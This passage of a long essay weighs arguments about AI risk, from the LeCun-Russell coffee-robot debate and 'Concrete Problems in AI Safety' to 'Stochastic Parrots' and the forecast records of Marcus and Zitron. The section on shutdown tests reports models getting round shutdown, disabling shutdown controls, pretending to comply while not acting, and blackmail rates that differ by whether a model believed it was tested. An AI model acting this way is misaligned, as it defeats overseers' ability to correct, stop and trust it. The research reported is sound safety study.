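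None of the three was an AI researcher, and their statements contained little argument. Gates offered the most, predicting that machines would first take over many jobs and, a few decades later, become intelligent enough to be a concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* granted that the tweet could sound overdramatic, but treated Musk's prominence as an inventor as a reason to listen. On Goldman's account of independent endorsements, the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because Musk was recommending Bostrom's book and Gates was agreeing with Musk.

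According to The Week's *Bill Gates*, Eric Horvitz, a specialist at Microsoft Research who had chaired the AAAI panel, contradicted Gates's view days before Gates stated it, saying he did not believe AI presented any great risks. Newspaper readers thus had to choose between the views of Microsoft's founder and one of its senior researchers, with few reasons from either.

### Overpopulation on Mars

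Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either problem might be real in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he used the comparison again in March 2016, this time about "killer robots".

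Ng's argument about timing came from his work. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the available texts that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Few outsiders would have known this about translation programs, and it was a sound observation about the systems of 2015, but it was a poor guide to how long the new ideas would take. The transformer appeared two years later, and language models now translate fluently, though they still learn from far more text than any person reads.

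Even a distant danger can justify early work. Yampolskiy answers objections about distance by saying that making AI safe may take longer than making it intelligent. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. His comparison is closer to the facts because companies were deliberately trying to build general AI.

Ng also said that most people he talked to did not think they were on a path to sentience or consciousness. Bostrom's argument does not require the machine to be sentient, conscious or evil.

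The rest of Ng's argument was about who may speak. He began with "For those of us shipping AI technology", and the interviewer contrasted him with people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", meaning Musk and Hawking. Ng's experience is a fair reason to prefer his view on the state of translation software, but shipping software had taught him little about the next century. Asked what he expected in forty years, he said that new algorithms were needed and gave no forecast. Practitioners did not all agree with him. The interviewer noted that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a poll to try to show what researchers thought, but Russell and Allan Dafoe disputed his reading of it.

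### Russell and the Puerto Rico letter

Practitioners could not easily call Russell an outsider, since many of them had learned AI from his textbook. In 2014 he, Hawking and two other physicists asked in a newspaper article whether people were taking AI seriously enough. He also restated the danger in the language of his field. A program that optimises some quantities and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extremes. A machine told only to maximise a harvest, for example, might drain the river. This version of the worry depends on a capable machine and an incomplete objective, both of which were familiar to engineers.

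In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and people such as Bostrom, and excluded journalists. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI beneficial as well as more capable. An attached list of research priorities covered topics from employment and law to methods of verifying and controlling AI systems.

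The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel, signed too. Their support made research on controlling AI respectable, but it is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because the letter did not mention extinction and people who disagreed about that risk could all sign. Musk then gave $10 million for what Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) called "cautious AI research". That summer the institute funded 37 projects, in a field that other researchers had recently associated with science fiction.

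### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They mentioned Bostrom's extreme scenarios but thought that researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without them. They described five problems:

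- avoiding harmful side effects;
- stopping a system from earning its reward by cheating;
- supervising a system when people cannot check every decision;
- letting a system try new actions safely;
- coping with situations unlike those in training.

Side effects show what changed in translation. A robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. Designers cannot list every object it should leave alone, so they might subtract a general penalty for disturbance:

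*score = reward for the task − λ × (difference between the room as it is and the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing)*

The number λ sets how much disturbance matters. Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points, that the direct route saves time worth 1 point, and that a broken vase counts as a difference of 5. With λ at 1, the direct route scores 10 + 1 − 5 = 6 and the detour scores 10, so the robot takes the detour. Comparing the room with its original state would be a mistake, because the robot would gain by preventing other people from changing anything. The hard part is measuring the difference so that a broken vase counts for more than displaced air.

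The vase in this problem, like humanity in Bostrom's, is something valuable that the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for gaining too much influence over its surroundings, which is close to Bostrom's fear of machines that gather resources. But they wrote about the behaviour of systems that engineers could build and test, which suited people with contributory expertise in machine learning. They left out the decisive lead and the treacherous turn. A method that protects vases from a simple robot may still fail with a system that can mislead its testers.

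### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave it to them, and AI systems have no such history. As evidence that intelligence and dominance are separate, they cited female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Their premise is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they drew a reassuring conclusion from it and did not discuss instrumental convergence.

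Russell raised it when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Russell described a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

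If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, leaving the person alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*. Pressing the button has a value of 1, which is higher whenever *p* is above zero. The best policy is therefore to press it, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or instinct for survival. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and within his model it is. Applying it to real machines requires four premises, and each came under attack:

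- The machine chooses its actions in order to achieve a fixed goal.
- Switching it off would prevent it from achieving that goal.
- It has an effective way to stop people from switching it off.
- Nothing in its goal counts against using that way.

**Pursuing a fixed goal.** LeCun answered that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system on an objective, and it then did its task without further regard to that objective. He said that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were debating the sex of angels. Russell replied that a more capable machine with the wrong objective would do more damage, and that one could see this without knowing how the machine would achieve its objective. LeCun was right about the systems of 2019, but today's agents do choose their own steps towards a task. Whether training gives them lasting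 goals of their own is a separate question.

LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of short errands, but it does not help someone who wants to stop the robot halfway. It also does not apply to a goal without an end, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

Zador objected that a robot would risk retaliation if it killed people, and that an all-powerful one could instead put a force field round its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. LeCun argued that a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise it would always win if it had similar computing power.

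Most of the dispute was over whether a robot would have a reason not to disable the person who might switch it off. LeCun thought that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. In Russell's model he is right. If the robot loses *c* points for disabling the person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot gains by pressing it only when *c* is smaller than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If that chance is 1 per cent, any penalty above 0.01 is enough to deter it.

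Thorstad has since stated the objection more generally in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals but still conflict with its goals as a whole, if they include respecting what people want. Concluding that agents will resist shutdown requires further assumptions about what their goals are and how much weight each one has.

Russell's side replied that designers cannot foresee every harm that needs a penalty. Russell cited LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had built a system to maximise clicks and later had to change it, as evidence that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun saw the same episode as ordinary engineering, in which people notice bad effects and update the objective. Both had a point, since Facebook did make the mistake and did correct it. But it corrected the mistake only after the harm had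 appeared, and its software had no means of resisting the correction, whereas Russell was worried about a machine that could resist.

Bengio took a position between LeCun and Zador on one side and Russell on the other. He agreed that people have more control over a machine's objectives than over one another's, and he did not expect dangerous machines soon. But he found it hard to rule out that some future AI could foil attempts to control its objectives, and he wanted research to start early. He also feared that one greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so they may have differed about how much risk is acceptable as well as about the facts.

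He liked Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting regardless has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the user can tell which case it is and will switch the robot off in the bad one, letting the user do so has an expected value of 7, so the robot has a reason to accept shutdown. It loses that reason if it is certain that it is right and the user sometimes makes mistakes.

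### What building experience added

LeCun could accurately describe from experience how engineers trained systems in 2019 and how Facebook revised its objectives. His experience was much weaker support for his prediction that future designers would always include adequate safeguards, because whether they do depends on competition and management as well as engineering. He has held the same view since.

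Bengio made the most specific use of practical knowledge, and he used it against a proposal from another practitioner, LeCun. LeCun had suggested that one AI could set the objectives of another, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network evaluates what another produces. Bengio replied that such learned evaluators tend to be biased. If engineers optimise a network against an evaluator that does not change, the network ends up producing a single kind of output. Engineers later met a related problem when they trained chatbots to score well on learned models of human approval.

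Russell's argument drew little on experience of building systems. His training in AI helped him state it precisely and made it harder to dismiss, but Omohundro and Bostrom had already published the central idea. Zador argued from animal behaviour. Nobody in the exchange had worked with the kind of autonomous machine they were discussing.

### Tests of shutdown

Such tests became possible once companies had built AI agents. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that Google DeepMind researchers then ran with clearer instructions. When they stated that shutdown took priority over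 the maths, all three models they tested complied every time, even when told they would be wiped and replaced.

The DeepMind team attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions and saw no strong evidence of a survival drive. LeCun could say that one clear sentence had been a sufficient safeguard. Russell could answer that his hypothetical robot had no survival drive either, and that these models had resisted shutdown because they had a task to finish. Some readers of the DeepMind post made a similar reply. The experiment cannot settle the dispute, because both men expect an unfinished task to cause resistance and both accept that a strong enough instruction can outweigh it. They disagree about whether designers will remember to include that instruction in every case that matters.

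In a later test with more realistic tasks, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-like computer work with a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits Russell's account, in which the behaviour appears when the goal requires it, though the low overall rate is consistent with LeCun's position.

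In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". This rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the risk. They also held that the studies do not refute the theory, which may apply only to more capable systems.

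*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents under more pressure. A simulated person left each agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents acted to avoid or delay the outcome in 26.4 per cent of episodes. In 43 per cent of those episodes, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but, according to the record of its actions, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

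Google models had both the highest rate, 64 per cent, and the lowest, 4 per cent, and the newer model had the lower rate. LeCun could take this as a sign that developers are learning to correct the fault. A reader of Bostrom would ask whether the newer model was better at recognising a test. An earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite gives some reason to ask. In it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote that the scenario was genuine, but only 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was being tested.

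## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the record of outside sceptics

While LeCun and Russell were arguing about future machines, other researchers were studying the harm that existing language models could do. These models learn to predict words from the words around them. In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether such models could be too big. They discussed how the models behave, how people would use them and who would bear the harms, but did not discuss extinction.

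### What the paper argued

Language models had grown very quickly. BERT, which Google first released in 2018, had up to 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues argued that the models' expense and harms were growing too.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that designing and training one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper objected that the people harmed by climate change were rarely the people who benefited from the models. Rising seas might submerge the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. It also argued that the high price of building models kept poorer researchers out of the field.

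Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of training text can still be narrow. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filters could narrow the range further. The makers of one large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex, and so lost some writing by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is too large to document afterwards, and wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

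A language model picks up the prejudices in the text it learns from. Researchers had already found that BERT associated mentions of disability with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abuse in response to harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues expected models to repeat and amplify these patterns, and expected the models' output to end up in the training data of later models.

The title comes from the paper's argument that a language model learns only the form of language and has no access to its meaning. Bender and colleagues described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, and called it a stochastic parrot. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are used to looking for an intention behind words. They may then trust fluent text even though nobody is answerable for its truth. Bender and colleagues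 cited a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper listed four names, but according to its acknowledgments it had seven authors, some of whom removed their names because their employer required it. Of those listed, Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was her student. Timnit Gebru, who had a doctorate in computer vision, had led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The fourth name, "Shmargaret Shmitchell", was a thinly disguised reference to Mitchell. In her slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) named the other three authors as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all Google researchers.

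In late 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. She said that she had not resigned but had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google had instead ended her employment at once.

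Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned and that Google had accepted her resignation. He said the paper was submitted for internal review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. More than two thousand employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

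Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and that Google ended her employment immediately, but they disagree about whether she resigned. Dean's criticism of the paper is easier to assess, at least for the published version, which does cite work on shrinking models and measuring their energy use. Disagreement over whether it gives that work enough weight is ordinary among scholars.

Five of the seven authors were practitioners at Google, a leading AI company, though their job was to study models and not to build the largest ones. Bender had contributory expertise in linguistics, the relevant field for a claim about meaning. It was therefore wrong to dismiss the paper as the work of outsiders, but readers could not have learned that from its first page, which did not mention Google. Practitioners' public silence is also little evidence that they are content when, as here, their employer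 can decide which criticisms they publish under their own names.

### How the claims have fared

Google's staff were right about the most striking emissions figure. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the translation model had caused about 3.2 tonnes of emissions, roughly 88 times less than Strubell's group had estimated. The group had assumed less efficient equipment and had not realised that Google ran most of its search for a good design on small versions of the model. Only insiders had the records to show this, and those insiders, including Dean, also had an interest in the answer.

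The larger claim has held up better. Google reported in 2024 that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 48 per cent since 2019, mainly because of its data centres and suppliers. Bender and colleagues had also pointed out that running a model could eventually use far more energy than training it, which matters more now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

Documentation of training data has become worse, as "Stochastic Parrots" warned. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had put together the training data. The paper was less accurate in predicting that models would preserve outdated attitudes because even large companies could not afford to retrain them often. Companies now release new models several times a year and let them search the web.

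Companies have learned to train chatbots to avoid open abuse, which Bender and colleagues did not foresee, but subtler prejudice has proved harder to remove. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what kind of person would say them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, though they described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback widened the gap between these direct descriptions and the models' responses to the dialect.

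"Stochastic Parrots" warned that people would mistake fluent text for the words of someone accountable, and that warning has come true. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes users who give AI systems unwarranted authority, emotional significance or moral standing.

The claim that no understanding takes place is harder to judge, because it rests partly on a definition. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, and a model has none, then no test result could show that it understands. But Bender and colleagues also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can test that. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the model's predicted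 moves changed to fit the altered board. The system had therefore built a model of a very simple world from sequences of symbols alone.

The word "haphazardly" in the paper's description of language models has held up worst. Bender and colleagues had wondered whether the effort going into large language models was leading research in the wrong direction. In November 2026 Anthropic models produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned the paper's phrase into a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Those systems are not quite what the paper described, since developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, but they grew out of the research whose value Bender and colleagues had questioned.

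Several of the paper's main points are judgments about what is acceptable rather than predictions, so later events can't test them. Bender and colleagues argued that decisions about very large models should consider environmental impact first, that developers should consult the people a system might hurt, and that imitating human beings crosses an ethical line.

### The distraction argument

Gebru later supported another criticism, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. The editors of *Nature* took the same view in 2023, urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Gebru also regarded the warnings as a diversion by people who had invested in AI companies.

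Critics usually make this argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in full. They began with four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
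- Politicians write laws about future systems.

The other premise is that these effects, if real, draw attention away from present harms. The argument also requires that each effect exists and that talk of existential risk causes it.

Swoboda and colleagues found gaps at all three points. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also gained great influence over policy, while playing down risks. California passed laws against deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some trade-offs are real. For instance, money spent on cleaning a dataset to reduce bias could do nothing to prevent extinction.

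One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. This is a reason to check their argument, and one step in it is weak. They point out that interest in present harms stayed level or grew as talk of extinction increased. But critics claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would have, which could be true even if that attention grew.

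Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about catastrophe. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

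This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which one worry makes a person forget another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that it is much weaker evidence about institutions, because funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited in a way that worry is not. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on biased hiring software. Researchers would have to track grants, staff and hearings to test whether concern about extinction diverts institutions from other harms. Even a strong effect would concern priorities, not the size of the existential risk.

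### Gary Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former professor at New York University, has probably published more checkable claims about AI than any other sceptic. He founded a small machine-learning company but never built a frontier system. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and defended the claim in Fortune (2025). He argued that the measures that improved as models grew did not capture genuine comprehension.

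Gary Marcus's record depends heavily on which of his statements one scores. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, he published a set of easy problems in 2020 that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. If he was claiming that language models could not solve such problems, he was repeatedly wrong. But in a passage that *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes, he granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right and denied that this solved the underlying problem. That claim is much harder to disprove, and much less informative, because it is consistent with any new model that still makes some kind of mistake.

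By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right. He listed among his successes that AGI did not arrive, that GPT-5 was underwhelming and that the economics of AI "look dubious". Nobody disputes the first, but "underwhelming" and "dubious" are matters of judgement, and he made the judgement himself. A high count also doesn't prove much skill, because someone who makes 17 predictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of coming true will get about 15 right on average. To show insight, a forecaster has to be right where well-informed people expected something else.

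Marcus had earlier given himself seven out of seven for 2024. At his invitation, a critic regraded that list by asking of each prediction whether it or its opposite was closer to the truth:

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's mark | What the mark turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20, judging by the computing power used to train them. |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | GPT-5 did not appear, but "reasoning" models did. |
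| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price. |
| Very little protection from competitors for anyone | 0.8 | Rivals caught up, yet the leading companies stayed the same. |
| No robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up | 1 | Nobody found one. |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies rushed to adopt AI. |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | The chip maker Nvidia made enormous profits, while leading labs lost money. |

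The marks add up to 3.25 out of 7. Marcus called the regrading uncharitable and was especially annoyed about GPT-5. He had a point, because he had beaten the consensus on the only measure he had named. In January 2024 one prediction market gave a 76 per cent chance that GPT-5 would appear before the end of the year. The market's Brier score on that question, where lower is better, is 0.58, while someone 90 per cent sure that GPT-5 would not appear scores 0.01. But Marcus had put his measure in brackets after the words "no massive advance", and the critic reasonably graded those words. Full marks for this prediction alone would raise his total to 4.25.

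The adoption forecast is vague in a different way. "Modest lasting adoption" could mean that few companies would adopt AI, or that many would try it but few would keep using it. The critic assumed the first meaning, and Marcus replied that trials are not adoption. Nobody could have tested the second reading at the end of 2024, because it was too early to know which companies would keep using AI.

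Some of his forecasts for 2026 have the same fault. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a rise in share prices cannot count against the forecast.

In a much larger assessment, Dave Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Gary Marcus's posts since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT judge them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He put the resulting Marcus AI Claims Dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub. Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* concluded that Marcus was right more often than not where the evidence could be checked, and that his best claims were specific and technical.

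Goldblatt gave more detail in an online discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. The evidence supported 57 per cent of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41 per cent of his 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble. His claims about security flaws held up well. His claim that AI was hitting a wall did badly, and he repeated it more often as the evidence against it grew.

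The overall verdict is less informative than these differences. Readers of the dataset found that many "supported" claims were opinions or truisms, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Suppose a writer gets 90 of 100 easy observations right but only 4 of 20 risky forecasts. The combined record is 94 out of 120, or 78 per cent, although four in five of the forecasts failed.

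Goldblatt conceded that Claude had scored the claims on its own judgment, and that the dataset recorded neither its reasons nor its sources. If Marcus is right that language models are unreliable, a language model's verdict in his favour is poor evidence for his claims. The results are useful for finding which kinds of claim to examine, but a person would still have to examine them.

### Ed Zitron's predictions

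Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public-relations firm, makes a mainly financial case that the AI industry is a bubble. Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu, a programmer who once worked at Google, says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the posts it linked to, and removed any that were untestable or bound to come true. He found the remaining predictions generally wrong, and the reasoning behind them wrong too.

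In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to be fired. Gemini reached 750 million users. In 2024 he argued that models could not improve much further, because nothing more could be done about hallucinations. Luu replies that anyone using AI at the time could see ways to reduce the errors, such as making a model rework its code until it passed its tests, though these methods were not yet widely used.

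Zitron's record depends on which statements a grader includes and how the grader reads them. A Reddit user counted one statement as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was literally correct, but Luu left it out because a company whose costs exceed its income must do one or the other.

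Leaving out near-certain predictions is justified because they can hide failures in an average Brier score. If a critic makes ten bold predictions at 99 per cent confidence and all ten fail, the average is 0.98, close to the worst possible score. If the critic adds 90 near-certainties at 99.9 per cent and all of them come true, the average falls to about 0.10. That is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50 per cent, although all ten bold predictions failed.

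Luu is not a neutral judge of Zitron's style. He calls much of the work nonsense, admits that long exposure to bad reasoning tends to make him careless, and expects his review to contain errors. But he identifies the statements he discusses and compares them with publicly available figures, so readers can check his verdicts, unlike Goldblatt's.

Marcus and Zitron mostly make claims about capability and business, so their records bear on timing and uptake. Marcus's accurate criticisms of hallucinations and security flaws also bear on behaviour, and they support his warnings about relying on faulty systems. None of the scores measures anyone's ability to judge the chance of a catastrophe. They are relevant to that question only when someone offers reassurance by forecasting that progress will stop, because that forecast has failed so far. The financial crash that Zitron expects would not make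 that forecast credible again. As Luu observes, if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, different people would profit from AI, but the models would still exist and people would keep using them.

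## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research on neural networks behind nearly all current AI. Nobody can say that they have never built the systems they judge, as people often say of critics such as Marcus and Zitron. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end human life, while LeCun has called such fears science fiction. Since all three share the same achievement, anyone deciding whom to believe about catastrophe has to look at their reasons and past forecasts.

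### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, then 75, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google, partly because of his age. He wrote on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had "acted very responsibly", as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He told the New York Times that he had not signed that spring's open letters about AI because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. His public silence before he resigned was therefore poor evidence of what he thought.

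In 2015 the best-known warnings about AI came from Musk, Hawking and Gates. The Associated Press wrote in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) that such warnings had become common among public figures, but that people were paying particular attention to insiders in AI research.

Hinton had long thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views. Part of the reason was his own research. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hinton had spent years looking for methods closer to the brain's. According to the discussion under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 essay on how far to trust the three men, Hinton told an interviewer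 that while working on one such method, he realised that backpropagation was simply going to be better.

Hinton gave further reasons at a conference that Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. Copies of a model can also share what they learn. If each of a thousand copies is trained on different material and they then combine the resulting changes to their connections, every copy gains from all the material, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to other people slowly.

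All this is evidence about learning, a subject on which Hinton has few equals. His argument that AI could lead to catastrophe also needed the premise that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for this idea, known as instrumental convergence, years earlier. Hinton's fame brought it a much larger audience, but his research did not add evidence for it.

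### Bengio changes his mind

In the 2019 exchange with LeCun and Russell, Bengio wanted research on control to start early but did not expect dangerous machines soon. He explained his change of view in June 2023 to Griffiths, who chairs the Munk Debates. The recent advances had alarmed him because they came mostly from adding computing power and data, with little new science. He thought the systems still lacked something like deliberate reasoning, but many people were working on that, and it might take them a few years or a few decades.

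Bengio feared that once very capable AI was widely available, somebody would give it harmful instructions, out of malice or misunderstanding. He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. Like Hinton, he accepted the argument from instrumental convergence, and he cited years of research on how hard it is to specify what people want.

Bengio said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, because governments had done little about climate change over decades. This is partly an argument about how much risk to accept under uncertainty, and his knowledge of neural networks gives him no special standing on that question. That knowledge does lend weight to his report that he had expected slower progress and had been wrong.

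### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, computer science professors from several countries, including China, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. A US congressman and a former president of Estonia also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

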